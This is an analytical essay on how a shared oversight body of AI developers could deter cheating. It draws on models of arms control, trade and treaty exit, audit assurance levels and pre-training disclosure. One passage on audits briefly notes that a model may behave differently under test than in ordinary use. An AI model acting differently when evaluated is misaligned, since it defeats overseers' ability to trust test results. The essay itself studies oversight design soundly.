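The following model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A developer belongs to a shared body whose rules require members to hold back any model that fails a test. Its latest model has failed, and breaking the rule would gain it $g$. It can cheat, meaning that it releases the model while hiding the failure from the body. The body then catches it with probability $p$, and being caught costs it $L$. Or it can openly leave the body and release the model, which costs it $E$, the exit cost. If complying counts as zero, cheating is worth $g - pL$ and leaving is worth $g - E$. The developer complies only if neither is worth more than zero:

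$$g \le \min(pL, E).$$

In every row below, $g$ is 100 and $L$ is 300.

| Chance of catching a cheat ($p$) | Exit cost ($E$) | Value of cheating | Value of leaving | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | −50 | +60 | Leaves |
| 100% | 40 | −200 | +60 | Leaves |
| 50% | 120 | −50 | −20 | Complies |
| 20% | 120 | +40 | −20 | Cheats |

Even perfect monitoring makes no difference if the exit cost is 40, because the developer would leave openly anyway. If the exit cost is 120, the body needs to catch only one cheat in three, because a one-in-three chance of losing 300 cancels the gain of 100 from cheating.

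Raising the exit cost without good monitoring can leave outsiders worse off. If the body catches only 20 per cent of cheats, a developer facing an exit cost of 40 does best by leaving, which everyone can see. At an exit cost of 120, the same developer stays a member and cheats, so customers keep trusting a promise it has broken.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) apply the same reasoning to treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* A punishment has to hurt the cheating state at least as much as cheating could benefit it. It doesn't have to match the harm to other states, even if that might seem fair. Similarly, fining an AI developer based on the damage from an accident could be too small a punishment if releasing early is very profitable.

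A member must also be unable to avoid losing the 300 by leaving after the body catches it cheating. If it could leave and lose only the exit cost of 120, a 50 per cent chance of being caught would mean an average loss of only 60, and it would cheat. The body could prevent this by holding a deposit from each member. Schelling suggests something similar for two people who distrust each other, which is to let a third person they both trust "hold the stakes."

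A shared body is more likely to catch a company breaking its promise if it can inspect more of the company's internal work. How much a company loses by leaving the body depends on how customers, investors and governments respond.

### Why a strict body may have few members

A developer also has to decide whether to join the body. Outside it, the developer would take the gain of 100 whenever the chance arose. Suppose the chance arises in 30 per cent of periods, and that cheating is unprofitable.

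Suppose a developer has a 0.3 chance each period of being tempted to break its promise, and would gain 100 by doing so. If the exit cost is 40, it will leave when tempted, so membership loses it an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 per period. If the exit cost is 120, it will comply and give up the gain, losing an average of 0.3 × 100 = 30. A developer that values membership at 20 per period will therefore join the first body but not the second. It would join only if the exit cost were at most about 67 and comply only if it were at least 100, so no exit cost can make it do both.

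Members of a weak body may have an excellent record of compliance until they face a serious temptation. Downs and colleagues warn against relying on such records. They were responding to scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states usually comply with treaties even without enforcement. Those scholars concluded that most breaches come from unclear wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that talks, technical help and openness work better than punishment.

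The reply compares treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra whose rehearsals have been cut can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music, so counting its mistakes is a poor way to judge whether rehearsals matter. States similarly choose which treaties to sign, and may avoid those they would be tempted to break. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done.

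In a numerical example by Downs and colleagues, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts them by 5 per cent. A deeper cut needs a longer punishment, and even a threat to punish forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general pattern has some historical support. When governments cut trade barriers further in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. A country that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling under the old rules, whereas a World Trade Organization ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it.

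Some weapons treaties fit this pattern less well. The agreements to remove intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War required large reductions but included few provisions for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist, but doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system was changing and its successor might have wanted fewer weapons anyway.

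A shared body of AI developers could likewise achieve an excellent record by setting tests that its members were already going to pass.

The example has so far assumed that membership is worth 20 in either body, but outsiders might value membership in a strong body more. If customers and governments know that members of the weak body will leave when it matters, membership might be worth only 5 to the developer, while membership in the strong body might be worth 50. The developer would then give up 30 to join the strong body but would not give up 12 to join the weak one. In a somewhat similar way, England's lenders lent the Crown more money, at lower rates, after it had accepted tighter limits.

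Sharing authority can make a promise credible only if outsiders can distinguish between the two bodies that hold it. Lenders could read Parliament's laws and see whether they were paid their interest. An AI company's customers would find it much harder to judge whether an inspection was thorough.

Outsiders can also learn something about a developer from whether it joins a strong body. A developer that expects to be tempted in 10 per cent of periods would give up 10 by joining, and one that expects temptation in 30 per cent would give up 30. If both value membership at 20, only the first joins. Outsiders can then infer that its promise is probably easier for it to keep, but the developer that most needs outside control stays out.

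### Paying for an exception

Trade agreements often avoid choosing between strict rules and wide membership by including an escape clause, which lets a government suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner show why using the clause should carry a moderate penalty. Governments will use it constantly if there is no penalty, but a government under severe pressure will abandon the whole agreement if the penalty is too high.

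In their model, pressure from domestic industries changes unpredictably, which changes a government's gain, $B$, from raising its trade barriers. An exception has a price, $k$, and $K$ is the highest price the government would pay to stay in the agreement. The government keeps its promise when $B$ is below both $k$ and $K$. It pays for an exception when $B$ is higher than $k$ and $k$ is no more than $K$. If both $B$ and $k$ exceed $K$, it abandons the agreement.

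The same idea applies to the AI example. Suppose a developer would gain 100 by breaking the rule in 25 per cent of periods and 400 in another 5 per cent. Suppose also that it would lose more than it gained by leaving the body or cheating, even when the gain is 400. Membership of a body that allows no exceptions then costs it 25 + 20 = 45 per period on average. If the developer can buy an exception for 120, membership costs it 25 + 6 = 31, since it complies when the gain is 100 and pays when the gain is 400. A developer that values membership at 40 per period would therefore join only if exceptions were available, and it would follow the rule five out of every six times it could gain by breaking it.

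Exceptions may also make it easier to agree on the rules. Rosendorff and Milner cite Fearon's argument that governments bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last, because they will be bound by its terms for longer. A government that can pay for temporary relief has less reason to hold out for perfect terms. But Rosendorff and Milner's formal analysis covers only two identical countries, and their historical evidence is only suggestive.

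Requiring a party to give something up in return for an exception can also help when outsiders do not know how strongly it is tempted to break its promise. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies trade agreements in which each government privately knows the political pressure it faces and could exaggerate it if exceptions required nothing in return. A developer could likewise exaggerate how much a delay would hurt it. If it has to give something up, it has a reason to ask for an exception only when the delay would hurt it badly.

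OpenAI's 2025 framework has an escape clause that applies if a rival makes an unsafe release. OpenAI must meet conditions to use the clause, but it doesn't have to pay. A shared body could charge members for using such a clause and could itself decide whether they had met the conditions.

But buying an exception is riskier in AI than in trade, because a developer may be unable to undo the damage from a dangerous release, while a government can later remove a temporary tariff. The most capable models may also be the most dangerous and the most profitable to release early. Paid exceptions therefore suit rules such as reporting deadlines better than a ban on releasing a model that has failed a test for a dangerous ability.

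### What a shared body adds to a hired auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor is delegating too. The auditor may be skilled and honest, and may care about its reputation with other clients, much as Schelling's insurance company does. The developer could also sign a five-year contract it cannot cancel, or let a government agency assign the auditor. A shared body therefore has to offer more than an outside check.

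A shared oversight body can compare developers. Suppose four developers each report about ten serious flaws in a new model and a fifth reports one. The fifth model may be unusually safe, or its developer may not have looked hard. An auditor who knows only the fifth developer might see nothing odd. An auditing firm that worked for all five could notice the difference, but only if its contracts let it use what it learned from one client to question another.

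Competitors sometimes trust a common agent to keep their secrets from one another. Schelling mentions companies that give trade secrets to a statistical bureau, which promises to publish only totals and averages and to destroy the individual figures. An AI inspector would have a harder job, because averages would not show which company broke a rule.

A shared body can also assign the examiner, which prevents a developer from shopping for a lenient one. A regulator could do the same. Suppose there are five auditing firms, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of spotting a certain flaw. A developer that must use an assigned firm has a 20 per cent chance of escaping detection. If it can instead get a preliminary opinion from all five and hire one that finds nothing, its chance rises to $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67 per cent.

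The advantage most specific to sharing authority is that rivals have a motive to enforce the rules. A hired auditor may lose a client by being strict, whereas a rival that is holding back its own model loses business if another developer secretly releases a similar one. The rival therefore has a reason to demand an investigation and to oppose waiving the penalty, and it has staff who can recognise suspicious results. England's Parliament was similarly useful to lenders because it represented people who stood to lose from a default.

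The same motive can lead rivals to abuse the rules. A competitor might make a false accusation to delay a better product, or ask for technical details it wants to copy. Independent staff could examine complaints without showing one company's data to another. This would combine pooled rules with delegated investigation, which Hooghe and Marks describe as separate choices.

### When members prefer to be lenient

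Rivals will enforce a rule against one another only if they want the rule to exist. Suppose a stricter test would cost each of five members 30 in delayed sales but prevent accidents that would cost each member 10 and the public 400. The test would cost the members 150 in total and avoid 450 in harm, but each member would be 20 worse off, so all five would vote against it and could then comply perfectly with the weaker rule they prefer.

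In this case, a shared body can be worse than separate auditors. If each developer hires its own auditor, a strict one might still expose one company and embarrass the rest into improving. A body controlled by all five could set one lenient test for everyone, leaving customers no stricter test to compare it with. Other industries that policed themselves provide some evidence of how often this happens.

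North and Weingast ask what kept Parliament from using its new power to enrich its own supporters. They argue that divided power made this difficult. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could approve it, and independent courts protected private rights. The governing Whig party also drew support from business interests that wanted limited government. These groups wanted different things, whereas five AI developers may all want cheaper tests and faster releases. Giving some votes or a veto to people who bear the risks would bring in a different interest.

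Approval by a shared body could also make a developer less careful if courts or customers accept the approval as an excuse. In the earlier example of the flawed model, the developer expected accidents to cost it 20. If approval cut that to 10, releasing the model would become more attractive. Schelling notes a related effect among unions that pool their strike funds. Each union has visibly less reason to avoid a strike because the others help pay for it.

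### When restraint makes breaking ranks more profitable

Even if all members want strict rules, compliance by the others can change what each would gain by breaking them. A developer that delays a release loses fewer customers if its rivals delay too, but if it releases while they wait, it may win customers from all of them.

The two effects may differ for large and small developers. Suppose a large developer would lose 100 by waiting while its rivals release, and a small one would lose 20. If the rivals wait, the large developer would gain 30 by releasing alone, because it already has most of the customers, and the small one would gain 150. Shared restraint therefore cuts the large developer's temptation to release from 100 to 30 and raises the small one's from 20 to 150. With an exit cost of 120, the large developer stays and the small one leaves.

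In the tariff example by Downs and colleagues, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefit as the required cuts get deeper. A body that persuades its members to give up more must therefore also ensure that they lose more by cheating or leaving. Otherwise, one small developer may leave and release its model, and the larger members will again lose customers for as long as they wait.

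## How much of what a developer knows can a shared body see?

A shared body can punish only the cheating it finds. The earlier model of a developer tempted to break the rules depended heavily on $p$, the chance that the body catches the developer. That chance is nearly 100 per cent if the developer sells the forbidden AI model to the public, but it may be close to zero if the developer uses it only internally.

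### What outsiders can see for themselves

| | Outsiders can see without help | The developer can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Large data centres and their power supply | What the machines are training, and for how long |
| Unreleased models | Rumours and leaks | That a model exists, and what it can do |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | Which tasks the company gives its models, and with what permissions |
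| Test results | Published results, and outsiders' own tests of public products | Failed tests, and how hard the testers tried |
| Safety staffing | Job advertisements and public departures | How many people work on safety, and whether managers listen to them |

Satellite images often show how a data centre gets its power, for example from on-site gas turbines, as Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* Belfield also argues that a cluster drawing a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, makes economic sense only for training a frontier model. If so, outsiders could tell where the largest training runs take place. But a company with enough customers might use such a cluster to answer their requests instead, and satellite images would not show the difference.

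A developer also has far more models than it sells. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists intermediate versions, research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A careful test of the public product may find nothing wrong while the company runs a much riskier system internally.

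Companies are in some ways easier to see into than states. An AI researcher can join a rival or talk to a journalist, while a weapons scientist who told a foreign government about a secret program might go to prison. Courts can order a company to hand over emails and test records. Millions of people use AI products, and any of them may notice a dangerous ability that the developer missed or left out of its report.

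However, this kind of information tends to come late or cover only part of the company's work. A former employee may know only one project and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. A lawsuit usually starts after something has gone wrong and can take years. Public products have filters that hide some of what the model can do. A rival deciding whether to hold back its own model can't count on these sources to reveal in time that the developer is secretly using the model it promised to withhold.

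### A comparison with nuclear inspection

Some weapons are easy to count from a distance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes how the great powers limited large warships between the world wars without inspections, because each ship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but later reached a similar deal in the SALT I talks. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could monitor missiles in fixed silos.

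In a nuclear weapons program, making the explosive material is fairly easy to monitor because it requires reactors, reprocessing plants or enrichment plants, which are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a weapon is hard to monitor because it takes less space and time, could happen at many military bases, and can pass for ordinary explosives testing. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

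A shared body can likewise see some parts of AI development more easily than others. It has a reasonable chance of noticing a large training run, which needs a huge data centre for weeks or months. Afterwards, the developer can train the model further for a particular task, connect it to new tools, or run thousands of copies inside the company. These steps can make the model much more dangerous, but they are harder to notice because they don't require a new data centre.

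Inspectors can weigh a stock of uranium and compare it with the plant's records, but a trained model is a file that can be copied without removing the original. The same computers can also be used either to train models or to serve customers. Interwar governments had a similar problem with aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Those governments never agreed on limits for air forces.

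The wording of a rule affects how much inspection it needs. Coe and Vaynman explain that limiting a technically advanced state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides have many. A ban on selling a model is likewise easier to enforce than a ban on training or using it.

### Why developers do not simply say what they know

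Fearon uses an example to show how secrets can cause a war. Two states are dividing $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. If both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from a war and will not accept less, so no split can satisfy both. The puzzle is why they don't compare their military secrets to find out who is mistaken.

Each side wants a good deal, so it may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or conceal it so that the enemy cannot prepare. In Fearon's model, one state announces how willing it is to fight before the other decides how much to take. If the first state can say anything without penalty, its announcement has no effect, except possibly where the other state chooses its demands at random. Weak and strong states would both use any words that led the other state to take less, so the other state would learn nothing from them. In July 1914, Russia warned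 that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

An AI developer has reasons to mislead different audiences in different directions. It may want investors to think its next model is extraordinary and officials to think it is harmless. It may want rivals to believe they are too far behind to catch up, or so far ahead that they can relax.

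Fearon's result assumes that talk is free and that the two sides will not meet often enough for reputation to matter. A developer that faces the same examiners at every release has more reason to be honest. Burdensome actions can also be informative, but only if a developer with something to hide would be less willing to take them. Opening the company to inspectors could be informative in this way if they would probably find what a dishonest developer was hiding.

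### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely use inspection to escape arms races. In their model, one state could secretly arm and the other watches it. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a period of secret effort produces the new weapon, $k$ its cost, and $\tau$ the chance that the watcher notices the effort. $W$ is what the arming state would get once it had the weapon, $V$ is what it would get after punishment, and $S$ is what the two states together save by having a deal. With $\delta$ discounting the future, a deal can deter secret cheating only if

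$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W-V)-k.$$

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most the arming state could lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the watcher notices it or because the weapon appears.

For example, ignore discounting and suppose that $\lambda$ is 10 per cent, $W-V$ is 400, $k$ is 5 and $S$ is 50. The temptation is then 35, and the watcher must notice at least 67 per cent of secret efforts. If $\lambda$ rises to 12 per cent, because the state has become better at building the weapon, the watcher must notice 84 per cent.

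Inspection could raise $\tau$ as high as necessary, but inspectors may also learn where a base is weak or how a missile works. The watching state might then do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the deal. Suppose the arming state is safe only if inspections catch no more than 75 per cent of secret efforts. A deal is then possible if the watching state needs inspections to catch 67 per cent, but not if it needs them to catch 84 per cent.

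In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides can always make a deal if inspection reveals only whether the state is arming, however strong the temptation to cheat. The model assumes that inspections cost nothing to run and never produce false alarms. Frequent false alarms would make agreement harder, because an honest state might be punished too. This is a serious limitation when applying the result to AI, where experts may disagree about whether a test result shows a real danger.

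Iraq is the starkest of their cases. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programs and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's refusal to give access as evidence of hidden weapons.

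Coe and Vaynman support the theory with documents showing that negotiators in three very different periods worried about exactly this trade-off. The arms races they examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but fear of inspection did not necessarily cause that share of the spending.

Much of an AI developer's safety evidence is in the same records as its trade secrets. Computing records that would reveal a forbidden training run also reveal costs and probable release dates. Training logs that show how a model acquired a dangerous skill may also show a rival how to build a better model. But companies face a smaller threat than Saddam did, and they can sue an inspector who breaks a confidentiality agreement. The trade-off should therefore be milder for companies in countries with working courts, though a rival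 would still know any useful idea that leaked, even if the company won damages.

### When knowing a rival's position increases the danger

A shared body must also decide what its members should learn about one another. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Chance gives each a capability $x$ between zero and a known maximum. Each then chooses a safety level $s$ between zero and one, and safety slows it down, so its performance is $k=x-s$. State $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

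$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}.$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 in performance gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if $m$ is 1, and a 98 per cent chance if $m$ is 20. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both sides equally. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ measures hostility between the states.

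Suppose that each state can see the other's capability and that the better performer always wins. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by $\eta$, up to the maximum of 1. With $\eta$ at 0.9, the risk of disaster depends heavily on how close the race is:

| Leader's advantage in capability | Safety level it chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
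| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0% |

Information about a rival can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the case where states know each other's capability with one where each state knows only its own. Averaged over all possible capability gaps, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only when leads are very decisive and hostility is high. In the example they plot, the two cases are equally risky when $m$ is about 6, where a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time. At lower values of $m$, knowing the rival's capability reduces the risk. States that do not know their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

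Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples include the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which showed the Americans that they were slightly behind and pushed them to hurry. When the Soviet Union boasted about missiles that nobody could count, the United States believed it was far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they were picked to fit each combination of gap and openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure.

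It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Several companies sell models of similar quality, so a small lead does not currently win the whole market. But a developer might behave as if a small lead were decisive if it expects that whichever company first reaches some future level of capability will stay ahead permanently. The model of the race also has only one prize and two racers, who cannot make an agreement.

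When developers agree to hold back, it also becomes important to know whether the others are keeping to the agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models AI firms that share the risk of a disaster. When that risk is high relative to their profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will give up first. Better evidence that rivals have stopped should therefore help, even if evidence that they are close behind would do harm.

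Ideally, a shared body should tell members whether everyone is complying while revealing as little as possible about who is ahead. This is hard in practice. A model fails a test for dangerous hacking ability because it is good at hacking, so when rivals learn from an announcement that a member is holding back such a model, they also learn that the member has one.

### Why silence proves so little

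In theory, a shared body hardly needs to investigate developers, because those with good results will publish them and everyone will assume the worst about the rest. If every developer knows its own safety score, from 0 to 100, and can prove it for free, the developer with 100 will publish. Customers then think less of those who stay silent, so the developer with 99 publishes too, and so on down the list until silence can only mean the lowest score. Economists call this unravelling.

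Developers with low scores stay silent if proving a score is expensive. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that customers pay one unit for each point they believe a developer has, and that testing and publishing cost 10. If all developers below some score $t$ stay silent, customers assume that a silent developer's score is about $t/2$. A developer with score $t$ earns the same by publishing as by staying silent when $t-10=t/2$, so $t$ is 20. If the cost is 30, every developer below 60 stays silent, and customers can't distinguish a score of 5 from one of 55. If the cost is 50 or more, nobody publishes. For AI developers, the cost includes any delay to the release and any secrets the results give away.

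The argument also depends on results that people can compare. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on one try in five. A developer that allows one try per test reports success in 20 per cent of tests, while one that allows ten tries reports 89 per cent for the same model. As long as each developer picks its own method, a low success rate may be due more to the method than to the model.

A developer may also stay silent to hide good news. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a research race in which firms may hide an early success. Under uncertainty, knowledge can spread to rivals only if one firm solves the first stage soon after the race begins. A developer may say nothing about a model because it is unusually capable and they don't want to alert competitors. Security is another legitimate reason for silence. Outsiders can badly misread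 a refusal made for reasons other than hiding bad news, as they did with Iraq.

A shared body could give every member the same test on the same date and split the cost among them. A missing result would then be more informative, because it would be a breach of the rules instead of a private choice. Members would still have to agree how much of each result to publish.

### What auditors can establish with more access

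Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

| Level | Time and access | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some with safety filters off; written statements from the company | How those versions perform on the auditor's own tests | Other models, and whether the company's statements are true |
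| 2, moderate | Months or longer; partial access to the workings of key models; samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, staff interviews | Whether the company ran a sample of its tests as described, and whether the model on sale matches the audited one | Anything outside the samples, and well-planned deception |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, detailed computing accounts, power to examine any concern | Subtle errors and many kinds of deception across the company | Whether the company has hidden something from auditors it knows well |
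| 4, very high | Continuous checks, with a full understanding of systems, hardware and management | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for |

At the two lower levels, auditors are more likely to find honest mistakes than fraud. Suppose a company has run 200 tests of a model and falsified 4 of the results. An auditor who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has about a 35 per cent chance of picking at least one of the falsified ones. In the earlier model with an exit cost of 120, the body had to catch one cheat in three, so this chance would be just high enough. If the company can influence which tests the auditor repeats, the chance could fall to zero.

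An accurate audit can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can change a model's instructions, filters or tools after the audit, and that components that are safe individually can be unsafe together. A company may also protect its public service well but guard its model weights poorly, in which case a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

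The two highest levels are still goals. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be ready by mid-2026 if auditors and developers invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets, and thought the other two were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The group includes staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, so some of its members know the practical obstacles well and might also benefit if companies bought more audits.

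A level 1 audit of one product could satisfy the White House accord of September 2026, even though it would reveal little about the unreleased models that rivals worry about most. A shared body could set one audit level for all its members. Otherwise, a member that allowed a deep audit might look worse than one that allowed a shallow audit, only because more of its faults were found. At any level, a model may behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

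### What developers could report before training

Most audits begin when a model already exists. Belfield proposes that developers share information before a large training run begins, with the public where possible and otherwise with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The proposal covers eight kinds of information:

- when training will start and end
- how much computing it will use
- what data it will use, including any biological sequences
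- how capable the model should be, and whether it may approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for dangers during training
- where the computers are, who owns them and how they get their power
- how the company protects the staff, buildings and systems involved
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

The dates, computing, data and expected capability that a developer reports should be roughly in proportion, so an examiner can check them against one another. Suppose a developer plans to use 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second. Together they would perform about $3\times10^{26}$ operations. If the developer reports only $10^{26}$, the examiner should ask what the chips will be doing the rest of the time. There may be an innocent explanation, such as repairs or serving customers.

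A developer could also invent figures that fit together. The check is much stronger if at least one figure comes from somebody else, such as the electricity supplier or data centre owner. It can reveal a mistake about a declared run or make a very large hidden run harder to explain, but it provides little information about small runs or what the company does with the model later. Forecasts can also be wrong, which is why Belfield wants companies to explain how they will monitor the model during training.

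The last item on the list is the easiest for outsiders to use. If a company says in March that an outside group will have six weeks to test a model, and the group gets four days in July, anyone can see that the plan changed. The company can't then claim that nobody had promised more time, though this doesn't establish that the tests were good.

Belfield acknowledges that developers may regard much of this as commercially sensitive, because dates and computing figures give clues to costs and releases. Belfield proposes weighing the commercial harm of disclosing each item against the public benefit. A company could state publicly that its security meets its commitments and give the details only to its government. Belfield also argues that giving commercial information to the public or a government should not raise the competition-law problems that sharing it privately with selected rivals might.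 A shared body that belongs to those rivals would have to handle such information with particular care.

### How to keep members' secrets from one another

Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could avoid the conflict between inspection and security by using a third party that reveals only whether each state is complying. They add that this works only if both sides trust the inspector to report cheating and keep everything else from their enemies. The infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows how that trust can fail.

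A body owned by competitors could keep its inspectors separate from its members. Each team would examine one developer and pass only its conclusions to a central office, so no member's staff would see another member's files. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. Such rules matter in a field this small because an inspector who joins a rival takes what they learned with them.

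One of the main reasons to have a shared body is to notice patterns across companies, and separate teams would make that harder. To deal with this, the central office could ask every team the same questions and compare short, standard answers, without learning how any of the models work.

When a body has few members, a published summary can still reveal one member's results. If a body with two members publishes the total number of serious faults it found, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's. With five members, four could pool their numbers to work out the fifth's. Publishing only whether each member passed reveals less, but it also gives outsiders less information for judging the inspectors. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a shortened report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

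Technology can sometimes let inspectors answer a narrow question without seeing anything else. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to check for banned missiles at a Soviet factory that also made permitted ones. The United States solved this with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the others. It had earlier proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but then decided that it could not accept them at its own sites.

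An AI inspector could similarly compare statistical signatures of the model on sale and the model it tested, without giving rivals a copy of either. Computing records protected against later changes could show that a declared training run used the machines as described. But signatures can't help inspectors detect a model they have never heard of, just as the factory sensor could not detect a missile that left another factory.

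## Is it cheaper for a company to leave than for a state?

Inspectors achieve little if a developer would gain more from breaking a rule than it would lose by leaving the oversight body. Companies seem more likely to leave than states, because a company can withdraw a public commitment by editing a web page, while a state that quits a treaty still has to deal with the same neighbours.

The difference between companies and states is smaller than it looks. States can lawfully leave most treaties at short notice, and often lose little money by doing so. Companies can drop today's AI safety promises with almost no consequences, but mainly because they wrote the promises that way. A company that wanted to bind itself could make promises that courts would enforce, and states have no comparable courts for their treaties.

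### How a state leaves a treaty

Most modern treaties contain an exit clause. According to Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, a state using one needs no other state's consent and often only has to send a notice. The notice is typically a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives a date and no reasons. A state that leaves this way has not broken the treaty, and because it acts in public, the other members can adjust. But according to Helfer (2010), in *Exiting Custom*, it remains legally responsible for violations it committed before leaving.

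Arms-control treaties usually also require a departing state to explain why it is leaving. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must describe those events to the other members and the UN Security Council three months in advance. Helfer notes that in most such agreements the departing state itself judges whether the events exist, so the others cannot reject its reasons. They do get three months to bargain, threaten or prepare.

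North Korea showed how to get around even that. It gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors had asked to see two undeclared sites, and suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. The other members have never agreed on whether this was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and its government evidently considered the weapon worth the resulting isolation and UN sanctions.

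Britain's departure from the European Union was slower. Under Article 50 of the EU treaty, a member that gives notice has two years to negotiate terms, unless all the governments agree to extend the talks. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after three extensions, still owing its share of spending agreed while it was a member. Leaving carried no fine, but it was difficult because Britain had to replace or do without everything membership had provided, such as open trade with its neighbours.

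### How often states leave, and what happens to them

Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 times a state joined. From 1975 on, some state left a treaty every ten days on average. But only 191 (3.5 per cent) of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member, which suggests that a few treaties lost many members. Older treaties lose members more often, and some of them were probably obsolete, so an exit doesn't always mean that a state found a promise inconvenient.

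Exits from organisations are rarer. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year. They counted only withdrawals from treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. States carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave come back.

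The two researchers therefore regard leaving mostly as a way to bargain. A member that leaves typically wants different policies from the others and is losing power relative to them, so it presses its demands while it still can. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, the body that coordinates international mail. It won lower costs and dropped the threat before its notice period ended. A large AI developer could use the same tactic to get an easier test.

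When a powerful state leaves an international organisation, others are more likely to follow, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in 2019. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), the same researchers doubt that withdrawals generally end an organisation, but find that losing a founding member raises the risk. A shared body of five AI developers would consist almost entirely of powerful founders, so one departure could harm it more than a state's departure harms an international organisation on average.

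A state's losses from leaving are harder to establish. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that withdrawal is associated with lower investor confidence and worse political risk ratings. Other governments also become less likely to sign treaties with the state that left or to elect it to the Security Council. But in economic organisations, where they could measure material losses, the losses were limited on average.

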